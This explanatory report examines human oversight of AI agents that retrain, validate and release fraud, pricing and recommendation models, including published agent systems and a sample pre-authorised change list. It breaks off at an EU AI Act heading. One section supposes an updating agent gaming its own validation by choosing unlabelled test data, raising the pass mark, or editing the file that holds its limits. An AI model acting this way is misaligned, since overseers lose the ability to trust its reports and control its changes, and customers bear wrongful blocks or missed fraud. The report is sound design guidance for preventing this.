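# Human oversight of automated decision systems when an AI sets the retraining, validation and rollback policy

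## How a decision system is updated, and what changes when an AI sets the rules

A decision system is software that makes or drives decisions about people or prices. Banks use them to block payments that look fraudulent, shops to set prices, and video and news services to choose what each person sees. Most contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data. They also contain settings such as a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a payment.

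Past data become less useful as the world changes, so firms retrain and replace their decision models often, in some cases every day. The update policy sets out when to retrain the model, what checks a new version must pass, how to release it and when to withdraw it. Until recently, engineers wrote these rules and applied them by hand or with ordinary software. Since 2025, some firms have given part of the job to an updating agent, an AI that applies, chooses or rewrites the update policy. The agent is typically a large language model with tools for writing code and running experiments, and it may be quite different from the decision model. Human overseers therefore have to monitor the agent's changes to the model as well as the model's effects on customers.

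### A card issuer

A hypothetical card issuer handles 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud model blocks 5,000 transactions a day, of which 800 are fraudulent. The model therefore misses 200 fraudulent transactions and blocks 4,200 legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Let through | 200 | 994,800 | 995,000 |
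| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model catches 80% of the fraud (its recall), but only 16% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent (its precision). Precision is low because fraud is rare. There are 999 good payments for every fraudulent one, so a model that blocks only 0.42% of good payments still blocks more than five of them for each fraudulent one.

Nobody at the issuer can know the figures in this table on the day, because missed fraud is confirmed only weeks later, through chargebacks (reversals of card payments that cardholders dispute). For fraud detection in general, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days between the decision and the true outcome. With a 30-day delay, the issuer would let through about 6,000 frauds before it had confirmed the first day's 200. Real issuers face the same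 difficulty. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, describes monitoring as extremely challenging when the true labels (the confirmed outcomes) are not immediately available.

A blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback, because no money moved. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring, meaning that the model's own decision hides the outcome. Missing outcomes of this kind distort measurement.

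### The update cycle

The production model, which makes the live decisions, scores each payment as it comes in. A few outcomes arrive within hours, when a customer calls to complain, but most arrive much later. At some point, a trigger starts retraining. According to Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, the trigger may be a person's request, a fixed schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in measured performance or a marked change in the incoming data.

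Before training, engineers or an automated pipeline check the data. Google Cloud says that malformed data, such as a missing field or a value of the wrong type, should halt the process so that people can investigate, while a significant shift in the statistics of well-formed data should trigger retraining. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that an upstream fault and a real change in behaviour can look alike to a monitor that tracks only the error rate. A firm that mistakes the fault for a real change will train its new model on corrupted data.

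Training produces a candidate, a new model proposed to replace the production model. A new threshold can also be a candidate. The candidate then goes through validation, the tests and judgement that decide whether a model is fit for its use. In Google Cloud's version, the candidate must outperform the production model on a test dataset. Engineers also check that it performs consistently across segments of the data, because the performance of a model that predicts better overall may still vary widely between regions.

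Promotion is the decision to make the candidate the production model. Many firms first make a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the candidate. If the results are disappointing, they return the decision system to an earlier version (a rollback). Because a rollback needs an earlier version to return to, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) counts keeping records of every production change as part of deployment.

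Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, stresses that the old model keeps serving while the new one is trained and deployed, so customers live with a stale model until the update is finished. A new model sometimes performs worse than its predecessor, so Sadeghian and colleagues treat retraining, rolling back, and alerting a person while keeping the current model as separate responses, each with its own trigger and cost. This scheme did not consistently beat simpler policies in their tests on 13 data streams, but it shows how much an update policy has to decide besides when to retrain next.

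### Why models go stale

Drift is a change over time in the incoming data or in how the data relate to outcomes. A change in the incoming data is weak evidence that a model needs replacing. If the card issuer's customers travel more in August, the incoming data change, but the model may still distinguish fraud from honest spending. If thieves switch from large purchases to small ones, the relation between amount and fraud has changed, and the model is now wrong. In a public dataset of 590,000 transactions, Dasari found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly by the second half of the data, but the expected loss of performance was absent or inconsistent.

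Operators worry more about the opposite case, in which a model's performance really does decline but there is no outward sign. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that performance may decline while the usual measures of system health, such as processor and memory use, remain normal.

In pricing, demand drifts. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes abrupt shocks, such as the fall in US airline demand after the September 11 attacks, from gradual ones, such as the effect of persistent inflation on what people will pay. Zillow, an American property company, bought homes to resell them but closed that business in 2021 after the market turned. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had lost about $304 million in one quarter after paying more for homes than it now expected to get for them.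 Fortune (2021) observed that pricing algorithms often learn from historical data that may give little insight into future prices, and that sales growth in the price range where Zillow seemed most active had dropped from 48% in May to about 3%. A backlog of renovations also hurt the programme, so outdated forecasts explain only part of the loss.

Fraud models go stale because fraudsters change their methods once the old ones fail. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), fraudsters also occasionally retry old attempts to check whether the system still catches them. A new model that detects this month's fraud but no longer detects last year's can therefore expose the firm to fraud it believed it had stopped.

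Recommendation models tend to decay less noticeably. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a model that predicts which items a user will click. Its developers froze the model's weights and tested it on successively later days. Its advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though it still received each user's latest history. The loss was small and measured over gaps of no more than four days, but it was enough for the developers to fine-tune the model daily.

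### Decisions and changes

A person reviewing a single decision checks whether the issuer was right to block a customer, using the payment, the customer's account of it and perhaps a call to the merchant. When the system is updated, the reviewer has to judge whether one model should replace another, which can't be determined from any individual case.

Suppose a candidate model at the card issuer would block 4,000 payments a day, of which 760 are fraud. It would refuse 3,240 good payments, compared with 4,200 for the production model, but let through 240 frauds instead of 200. A reviewer who examines blocked payments one at a time would see an improvement, because 19% of the blocks would be right, up from 16%. The reviewer would not see the 40 additional frauds, because the system did not block them. Whether the candidate is better depends on whether sparing 24 customers a wrongful refusal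 is worth one more missed fraud, a policy question that customers will not raise in their appeals.

A firm needs control over which model goes live, even if it has a large appeals team. It also needs people who can review individual cases, because a well-judged change in the model does nothing for a person whom the new model still wrongly refuses.

Models that adjust themselves make it harder to tell what counts as a change, because nobody may think of a nightly adjustment as one. The Bank of England's *PS6/23*, a policy statement on model risk at UK banks, places models that recalibrate dynamically under the same expectation as model changes. This seems right, because a customer whose payment fails under the new settings is affected in much the same way whether the firm called the change a recalibration or a replacement.

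### Four degrees of delegation

Firms differ in how much of the update cycle they automate. At one end, a person decides each update. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and found, contrary to their expectations, that keeping models in service was largely manual. Retraining often ran on a schedule, but engineers reviewed and authorised each stage of deployment by hand and stood by for failures. An AI can still do much of the work when a person makes the decision. In *AURA* (2026), agents diagnose faults in a recommender system and propose fixes, but they cannot alter the production data, and only a named engineer can promote a change.

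The next degree is software that applies rules people wrote. The issuer's pipeline might retrain every Sunday and promote the candidate if it misses no more than 210 frauds a day on a fixed test set. Nobody reviews the individual updates, but a person chose the limit of 210 and the script cannot change it. Nirujan and colleagues describe such pipelines, which automatically block any model below the required safety thresholds.

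An AI can also choose within limits that people wrote. The issuer might let an updating agent pick the training data, move the threshold within a band and decide which candidates to promote, as long as it never blocks more than 6,000 payments a day. *A/B Agent* (2026), a system that devises and tests recommendation strategies, works roughly like this. Human experts stop system-level risks before deployment but do not change the agent's strategies or intervene in its judgments of benefit.

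In the most extreme case, an AI rewrites the rules themselves, including the pass mark, the test set, the release schedule and the conditions for a rollback. *AgenticRS-Architecture* (2026) describes a design that comes close. Agents for data analysis, model design, training and deployment continuously generate and update the components that respond to users, and one of them keeps changing the features that the other models can observe. Because this is a design, it is better evidence of what engineers would like to build than of what firms already do.

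Control over the rules can matter more than control over any one model. Dasari simulated several retraining policies in 3,933 runs. The choice of policy alone changed accuracy after a drift by 15 to 55 percentage points when the model stayed frozen between retrainings, but it hardly mattered when the model also learned a little from every new case. The simulations used a simple linear model, so the size of the effect will not carry over to a large fraud system, though many production models are also frozen between updates.

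### When the party being judged sets the test

Validation is a judgement on the work of whoever produced the candidate. When an updating agent chooses within limits or rewrites the rules, it is partly judging its own work.

A fixed script would reject the earlier candidate, which misses 240 frauds a day, because the limit is 210. An agent that can choose the test might evaluate the candidate on the last ten days of transactions, for which hardly any chargebacks have arrived, so the candidate would appear to miss almost no fraud. If the agent can set the pass mark, it might raise the limit to 250 and cite the 960 customers a day whom the new model would spare. If it also controls the remedy and losses rise after release, it might retrain again where a person would have gone back to the old model. Each of these choices can be defended with a reasonable argument, and none requires an intention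 to deceive. An agent judged by how many candidates it promotes could arrive at all of them by trial and error, and the log would show a series of models that passed.

People also validate their own work, and bank regulators have long worried about it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to bring about a change. It also mentions the misaligned incentives that can arise between model developers and validators. An updating agent makes this problem worse mainly by removing separations that used to exist by default. A developer and a validator are at least two people, usually with different managers, whereas a single agent can propose, test and promote a candidate in one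 run, many times a week.

The same guidance applies to traditional and non-generative models, so the issuer's fraud model would ordinarily fall within it, but an updating agent built on a language model would not. For such tools, the regulators refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices. The guidance is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

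A firm also cannot count on the agent to come with adequate controls. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 agents for data-science work and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. Some later systems have stronger controls. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose and test changes to recommender systems. Its design permits the language model to be wrong only on matters of judgment and leaves every objective fact to deterministic code. This guards against invented test results, but it does not settle who chooses the test, because that choice is itself a matter of judgment.

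## Mapping which decisions the AI makes

Overseeing such a system begins with an inventory of decision rights, which lists each decision in the update cycle and who or what makes it. Without one, a firm may believe that an engineer chooses its new models when the engineer really picks from a shortlist that an agent drew up, using tests that the agent also chose. The inventory should answer seven questions:

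- Who sets the objective?
- Who decides when to train a new model?
- Who sets the pass mark?
- Who lets a candidate into live tests?
- Who approves full release?
- Who can order a rollback?
- Who may change the answers to the other six questions?

Firms easily overlook the last question. Suppose the card issuer's policy says that a risk committee sets the limit of 210 missed frauds a day, but the updating agent can edit the file that holds the limit. The agent then controls the limit in practice. The inventory should therefore also record what enforces each answer. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weak enforcement, because a language model can misread or ignore it. A check in ordinary code is stronger, as long as the agent cannot edit that code.

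Published accounts of four systems show how differently firms divide these rights. All four systems handle recommendations or advertising, and the firms reported the results themselves.

### Agents that run live tests

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, built on Google's Gemini language models, that work on YouTube's video-ranking models. The agents share an Experiment Journal, which records past configurations and their results. The Offline Agent activates every five minutes. It proposes changes to the model's code, trains candidates on the latest day's data and scores them with a proxy metric, a quick substitute for measuring YouTube's goal of long-term user satisfaction, which takes days or weeks to show.

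The Online Agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal and enters the best into A/B tests, in which some users get a candidate while a comparison group stays with the production model. It then collects the results and ends the tests of candidates that have fallen in the ranking.

Engineers present the initial research idea and, at the end, review the metrics the Online Agent has collected. The agent's prompt contains guardrail metrics, which a candidate may not worsen beyond a set amount. In the published example, one metric may rise by no more than 1%. Wang and colleagues describe no separate check in code, so on their account the limit depends on a language model following an instruction.

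The system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand. Its language-model fees came to about $20,000 over six months. The individual gains are small. On the video watch page, the seven changes that Wang and colleagues report moved a site-wide metric by between −0.02% and +0.06%. A new training procedure raised it by 0.06% (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.09%). The interval excluded zero for four of the seven changes. The largest gain came on another part of the site, where a new model structure raised that part's own metric by 1.10% (interval 0.98% to 1.22%).

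The paper does not specify the site-wide metric, but if it were viewing time, a gain of 0.06% would add about two seconds to each hour. No engineer could notice that by using the product, so the final review can be no more reliable than the metrics the agent presents. Wang and colleagues also calculate that, on the site-wide metric, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months. They don't report how many experiments failed, so the success rate is unknown.

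The inventory should list the journal separately, because whoever controls it has a large influence on what the system tries next, and at YouTube the agents write it themselves. In an offline comparison averaged over six runs of 70 ideas each, the agent with the full journal reached a normalised loss of −0.84, while the agent without any history reached 1.05 (lower is better).

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built AgentX on a similar loop. A Brainstorm Agent turns a loose request, such as "increase watch time", into a ranked list of proposals. A Developing Agent writes the code, and an Evaluation Agent analyses the A/B test and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Over three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed validation, 100 went into live tests and 10 qualified for full release. The developers credit the changes to the main feed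 with a 0.561% rise in time spent in the app, and the changes to local services with more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. Each copy ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but engineers' ideas succeeded more often (5.1% against 2.7%).

*AgentX* describes a system that "autonomously generates, implements, evaluates, and learns from" experiments, but people take part at several points. After agents and software have screened the ideas, a reviewer can approve, revise, defer or reject those on the shortlist, though the paper does not say when this review is compulsory. The review's 28% pass rate is poor evidence of strict human judgement, because 64.7% of the rejected ideas conflicted with settings that other experiments or traffic groups already held, and only 1.2% were rejected for being weak or risky. A person must also create each A/B experiment before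 an agent can fill in its settings.

The paper is less clear about who authorises full release. The developers define a "launchable result" as one that qualifies for full rollout, and in a separate study of model changes they also require approval at a launch review. The monitoring agent's instructions forbid it to trigger a rollout. These details suggest that people make the decision, probably engineers or managers at the review. But the paper never names the person or role with final authority, so a firm that copied the design would have to assign that authority itself.

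The developers' scoring of the Developing Agent is also awkward for oversight. They rate its code on eight measures, and 18% of the total score depends on whether a person had to intervene. This makes sense as a count of rescues, but an engineer who stops a harmful change lowers the score as much as one who repairs a broken build. A firm that selected its agents by such a score would therefore favour those that people correct least.

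Kuaishou's *A/B Agent* divides decision rights differently. Human experts check for system-level risks, and the agent judges whether a strategy is beneficial. In one e-commerce trial, the agent tested five successive strategies in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic. The fifth raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%). The second slightly lowered all four guardrail metrics, although each interval included zero. Two systems at the same company give people quite different powers, so a firm needs a separate inventory of decisions for each system.

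### Agents that stop before live tests

Meta described its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank advertisements, in a March 2026 engineering post. Its two main parts are the Planner, which an engineer uses to draw up a set of experiments, and the Executor, which runs them. Because training can take days, the Executor shuts down while a job runs and resumes when the results arrive. A typical plan tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the budget on the best combinations.

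The engineer must confirm the plan and its computing budget before work begins, and the agent pauses or halts runs that reach the agreed threshold. Engineers also grant access through a checklist, and the agent may work only in the code for ad ranking. Within those limits, it can change the plan after a failure without asking anyone, for example by dropping a job that has run out of memory.

Meta leaves "final approvals" to people. The post doesn't describe a pass mark, live tests or rollback, so three of the seven questions go unanswered. Meta reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, but this is hard to interpret because the post doesn't define the accuracy measure or give an uncertainty interval. The figure also can't be compared with YouTube's results, which are in hundredths of a percent.

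The staffing figures are more informative. Three engineers produced proposals to launch improvements for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. Early users went from one proposal to five in the same time. Meta does not report how many of these proposals it launched. If the number of approvers stays the same, each proposal will get about a fifth of the attention it used to.

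NetEase, a Chinese games and internet company, draws the boundary more precisely. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the company's system for DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Several language-model agents, each with its own specialism, propose changes independently. They then combine and debate the proposals, and other agents try to refute those that remain. Ordinary software decides which proposals are eligible. The agents may rank these, but the software runs only the first and can still reject it before training starts. An agent writes the code, then ordinary software trains the candidate, extracts the metrics and applies the guardrails.

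Engineers set the objective, the offline test, the guardrail metrics and the parts of the code that the agents may change. A check before training rejects any proposal that would alter the frozen objectives or the evaluation code. Within these limits, the agents have wide freedom to invent models.

AutoLR has two human gates, steps that cannot proceed until a named person approves them. Engineers choose which candidates enter A/B tests, and a meeting called Launch Review decides on full release. Zhang and colleagues identify the approvers only by these roles. When a candidate scores well enough offline, the software makes it the baseline for comparing later candidates, without human approval. This happened in 3.82% of completed evaluations in one feed and 5.03% in the other, or about 70 times in 1,586 evaluations. None of the promoted candidates could reach users without passing both gates,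 but each promotion changed what the next candidate had to beat, and some may have been due to noise.

Nine Launch Reviews recorded positive results in live tests. Eight reported increases of 1.01% to 1.73% in the total time users spent on content. Zhang and colleagues add these up to 10.83% but warn that the sum is not an overall treatment effect. They also acknowledge lacking confidence intervals, the number of candidates behind the nine successes, and complete records linking offline candidates to the versions in live tests. The nine reviews show that AutoLR's candidates can withstand human scrutiny, but not how often they do.

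### How AgentX revises its own instructions

Of the four accounts, only *AgentX* describes agents that rewrite other agents' instructions. The developers call the method semantic-gradient-based prompt optimisation. The "gradient" here is a written diagnosis of what an agent did wrong, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is a calculation that shows how to adjust a model's weights.

The process begins with a sample of past sessions involving one agent. An evaluator, itself a language model, extracts the requirements that users stated in those sessions and writes a report on where the agent fell short. It might find that the agent ignored a constraint or took steps in the wrong order. A second language model then edits the agent's instructions to fix the problem. Finally, AgentX runs the old and new instructions on the same set of tasks, and an evaluator scores both. The system adopts the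 edit if

score(new) − score(old) > ε,

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts. The edit must also pass a safety check, which confirms that it preserves the required output format, the limits on tools and the requirements for human review.

Each revision can change only one agent's instructions, validation rules, output format and rules for using tools. The language model, the tools, the workflow and the other agents stay fixed. The paper's conclusion also mentions updating workflows and the underlying model, but its detailed description of the production method excludes both. Changing one agent at a time lets the developers trace a difference in the scores to a particular edit.

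Over five rounds of revision, the average score of an idea-generating agent rose from 75.15% to 98.00%. The first edit made the agent restate the target metric, the hard constraints and the need for human review before it proposed anything. The code-writing agent's tasks come from past code changes that people had approved, and the evaluator compares the agent's work with the hidden original. On one complex module the score rose from 2.60 to 4.90 out of 5. In another case it fell from 3.67 to 1.80 because the evaluator had misdiagnosed the fault, and comparing the old and new instructions is meant to reject such edits.

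The rise to 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. Language models write the idea agent's test tasks and score the answers, and they produce new tasks and scoring criteria in each round, so each round's score comes from a different test. The criteria are also based on what users asked for, so if an edit removed a precaution that no user had mentioned, the score might not fall, and only the safety check could block the edit.

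The developers do not mention anyone approving these edits. They also applied the method to the agent that validates ideas, so AgentX can revise how it screens its own proposals. This right belongs under the seventh question of the inventory. A reviewer who looked only for changes to the recommender would miss a change to the screening, because it leaves the recommender the same.

### The four systems compared

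| Decision | YouTube | Meta | AgentX | AutoLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Engineers supply the initial idea; an agent can rewrite the training reward | Engineer and agent plan the experiments together | User states a goal; an agent fills gaps with cautious defaults | Engineers |
| Start of training | Agents | Agent, within an approved budget | Agents | Software, for the top-ranked proposal |
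| Pass mark | Online Agent ranks candidates, with limits in its prompt | Not described | Thresholds for each business area; an agent gives the verdict | Engineers define the test; software applies it |
| Entry to live tests | Online Agent | Not described | A person creates the test; an agent configures it | Engineers |
| Full release | Engineers review the metrics; final authority not named | People | Launch review; final authority not named | Launch Review |
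| Rollback after release | Not described | Not described | Authority not named | Not described |
| Changes to the rules | Not described | Engineers set limits; the agent adapts the plan within them | Agents revise one another's instructions | Engineers |

In the abstract of the YouTube paper, Wang and colleagues claim that the system can "autonomously generate, train, and deploy" model changes, but engineers review the results at the end. They also put the engineering time for each experiment at zero hours, which is compatible with that review only if engineers look at a few finalists and leave the other experiments to the agents. In such papers, "autonomous" usually describes the work between two human decisions, so the inventory has to establish how much those decisions cover.

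The systems differ most in who decides which models enter live tests. This decision matters even when people control full release, because a live test already affects customers. If the card issuer let an agent send 5% of its traffic to any candidate it selected, 50,000 payments a day would pass through a model that no person had approved. AutoLR's first gate prevents this, while YouTube's Online Agent assigns the traffic itself.

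The training row also leaves out the usual reason for retraining a fraud model, which is that the production model has gone stale. The agents in these systems train a model to test an idea, and none of the four papers explains who decides that a stale model needs replacing. The blanks for rollback don't prove that these firms lack a procedure, because developers writing about successful launches have little reason to describe how they undo bad ones. But none of the papers offers an example of how to assign authority over rollback.

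### Fraud and pricing

There is little public evidence of comparable delegation in fraud detection and pricing. *SAGE* (2026) describes three agents that build a fraud model from a dataset. The first examines the data, the second chooses an algorithm and writes a training program, and the third rewrites the program until the results stop improving. The user supplies only the data and the name of the column that marks fraud. The agents have great freedom over how to build the model, but their work ends before live tests, release and rollback.

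*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), which covers language models for work on fraud and money laundering, comes closer to delegated validation. Before a new model or prompt goes into production, a panel of language models scores its output against criteria that human investigators wrote. For written narratives, the panel preferably compares the output with the current model's. The designers check whether reordering the answers changes a judge's verdict, and they accept a judge only if it is stable and agrees with people. The AI thus decides whether a change meets a standard that people control.

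In the closest examples from pricing, the AI suggests or sets prices, not the update policy. *LLP* (2025) describes a language model that suggests prices to people selling second-hand goods online, who make the final decision. In a 10-day A/B test, 17% of sellers accepted its suggestion unchanged, compared with 6% for the earlier method. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the payment company Visa, notes that nobody has systematically tested whether language models can price well in real markets. In its simulated market, even the best of 11 models earned less than a third of the profit possible with perfect hindsight.

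Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Publishing the rules for updating a bank's fraud model would help fraudsters, so some firms may well delegate more than they disclose. Even so, the card issuer should hesitate to give its agents the rights that YouTube gives its own. A recommender's live test can produce useful results within days, but most chargebacks take more than a week to arrive. An agent that ranked fraud models after a week would therefore tend to favour whichever model blocked the fewest payments.

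## Setting limits on what the AI may change without approval

A firm can approve certain kinds of change in advance, within stated limits and tests, and let the updating agent make these pre-authorised changes by itself. Any other change goes to a person. This is a middle course between requiring approval for every change, which would limit the agent to its reviewers' pace, and requiring none, which would make the firm lose control of its own decision system.

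*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the software company Pheo, for agents that turn repeated tasks into scripts. People decide beforehand which kinds of task may have scripts and how much work the scripts may take over without review. Automatic checks then run within those limits, and a person still authorises each promotion. The card issuer would go further by letting some changes go live without individual approval, so its list has to be more precise.

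### What the list should contain

The list should describe each permitted kind of change narrowly enough that two engineers would agree on whether a given change fits. "Retrain on newer payments, with the same inputs and the same type of model" meets that test, while "Improve fraud detection" would cover almost anything the agent did.

Each kind of change also needs a maximum size. Weber and Taneja's main check compared the steps a script took with the steps the original agent took, but not the values used in each step. In a stress test of 80 awkward questions, the system answered 50 with scripts and got 13 wrong, and the check could not have caught 11 of the 13. A rule that lets the issuer's agent "adjust the threshold" has the same gap, because it permits a move from 0.90 to 0.50 as well as one from 0.90 to 0.89.

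Every permitted change should have its own test, with a pass mark that people set before the agent starts work. The list should also cap how often the agent may act. Because of the 30-day wait for chargebacks, an agent that makes one change a week will put four more live before anyone knows how the first one performed, and an agent that makes one a day will put about 30 more live.

Finally, the approval should expire, because the people who gave it based their decision on conditions at the time. For a fraud model, the approval has to last long enough for outcomes to be confirmed. A 90-day approval gives reviewers about 60 days of confirmed results when they decide whether to renew it, while a 30-day approval would give them almost none. The approval should lapse early if the firm replaces the language model behind the agent, since the new model may use the same permissions quite differently.

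### Why small changes need a cumulative limit

A limit on the size of each change does not limit their combined effect. If each change raises the block rate by a fraction *d*, then *n* changes multiply it by (1 + *d*)ⁿ. Twenty changes of 2% would therefore raise the block rate by about 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). The card issuer would block about 7,430 payments a day instead of 5,000. Even if the stricter settings caught every fraud, it would block about 6,430 good payments a day, up from 4,200.

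The remedy is to compare each candidate with both the current production model and a fixed reference, the last version that a person approved. Suppose the issuer allows a total change of 10% from the reference. Four successive rises of 2% compound to 8.2%, which is within the limit. A fifth would bring the total to 10.4%, so the agent would have to ask for approval.

A cumulative limit on changes works only if the reference version stays fixed until a person approves a new one. AutoLR changes its baseline automatically, which may be harmless in offline research, but if a cumulative limit used such a baseline, the total change counted against it would reset to zero after every promotion.

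A simulation from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab shows how far a system's outcomes can shift while every component passes its local check. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) modelled 200 credit-scoring components that assess two equally creditworthy groups, one of which has thin credit files and therefore noisier risk estimates. Each component lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty, and a shared signal about losses made the components slightly more cautious at each of 400 steps. The local check tested only whether a component treated applicants with the same score alike. Every component passed throughout, while the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41.

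When a monitor tracked the gap itself and reduced the components' authority, the gap stayed at 0.052, close to the chosen limit of 0.05. The researchers built the steady increase in caution into the simulation and gave the monitor immediate access to the true gap. The result therefore demonstrates the mechanism but gives no estimate of how often real lending systems drift this way.

The set of blocked payments can also change a lot while the block rate stays the same. If the production model and the reference version each block 5,000 payments a day but only 4,000 of those are the same, the production model blocks 1,000 payments a day that the reference version would have allowed. The issuer can catch this by counting the payments that only one of the two blocks, here 2,000 a day.

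De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a more general statistic that compares the observed mix of decisions with the expected one:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. M₂ is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that online purchases used to make up 50% of the issuer's blocked payments, purchases abroad 30% and purchases in domestic shops 20%. If the first two shares swap places, M₂ falls only to 0.96, although the issuer now blocks 2,500 payments abroad each day where it used to block 1,500. A firm that used M₂ would have to work out from its own data which values should cause alarm. The count of disagreements is easier to interpret, and it also picks up changes within a category, which M₂ misses.

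For either measure, the reference version should keep scoring live payments in the background, without affecting customers. Otherwise the issuer would have to compare this week's blocks with last month's, and chance alone typically moves a daily count of 5,000 by about 1.4%, which is nearly as large as the 2% limit. When both versions score the same payments, most of this noise cancels out.

### An example for the card issuer

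The figures in this one-page list are illustrative. The issuer's deployment software should enforce them, in code that the agent cannot edit.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approval | Head of fraud risk (named person), 1 November 2026 |
| Reference version | Model 12 with a threshold of 0.90, which blocks 5,000 of 1,000,000 payments a day |
| Permitted changes | Retrain on newer payments with the same inputs and type of model; move the blocking threshold; block a new fraud pattern under the emergency rule |
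| Size of one change | Number of blocks within 2% of the production model's, on the same payments |
| Required tests | No more than 210 missed frauds a day on the fixed test set; for every listed customer group, no more than 5% more good payments refused than under the reference version; the version kept for rollback starts and scores a sample correctly |
| Frequency | One retraining or threshold change a week |
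| Total change from the reference version | Number of blocks within 10%; a different decision on no more than 1,000 payments a day |
| Emergency rule | Up to 500 extra blocks a day for 72 hours; the agent alerts the duty manager at once, and only the manager can extend the period |
| Always needs approval | New data sources or inputs; a new type of model; any change to the tests, the limits, this list, the code that enforces it, or the agent's instructions and permissions |
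| If a change fails a test or exceeds a limit | The agent stops making changes, the production model keeps running and the duty manager takes over |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval, or at once if the issuer replaces the language model behind the agent |

The candidate from the first section, with 4,000 blocks and 240 missed frauds a day, would exceed the size limit and fail the fraud test, so a person would make the decision.

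Because the limit of 210 missed frauds is an absolute number on a fixed test set, twenty successive models could each pass and the last would still miss no more than 210. If the rule instead let each candidate miss 5% more frauds than its predecessor, the number could climb from 200 to about 530 over the same twenty changes. Firms should use absolute limits where possible and add a cumulative limit to any relative ones.

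The issuer chose the 10% figure by judging the effect on customers. At the current mix, 500 extra blocks a day would include about 420 good payments, and the issuer wants a person to look again before the number goes any higher.

### The FDA's change control plans

Medicine has the most developed official version of such a list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that significantly changes a device must generally apply again. For software that its makers expect to retrain, this could mean an application for every new model. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

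The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance sets out the same three parts in detail:

- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes. The agency recommends a limited number, each of which the manufacturer can test, and asks how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically. For automatic updates, it suggests stating boundaries.
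- The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It ties each change to a test, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), notes that manufacturers should assess the impacts both individually and cumulatively.

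The card issuer should copy two other features. First, a manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself must generally return to the FDA, so it cannot widen the plan on its own. Second, the FDA requires something like a fixed reference version. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A version changed under the plan can be used for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

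Some of the template depends on having an outside regulator. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before it takes effect. A manufacturer that departs from the plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can then seize the device or seek a court order. The card issuer would approve its own plan and decide its own penalties. It can make the approval somewhat more independent by having its risk function, rather than the team that runs the agent, approve the list.

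Other parts of the FDA's approach assume a medical setting. The FDA wants public documents to summarise the planned changes and the performance that each must reach. This helps doctors, but publishing the same details about a fraud model would help fraudsters even more. Unlike diseases, fraudsters will also change their methods within days to evade a model, so a fraud plan needs a faster emergency route than a typical medical plan.

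The FDA's guidance allows for software that updates itself continuously, but the manufacturer still specifies the changes. An agent that devises its own changes has more freedom. To follow the FDA's approach, the issuer would have to describe the permitted results in advance, even if it let the agent decide how to achieve them.

### The EU's AI Act

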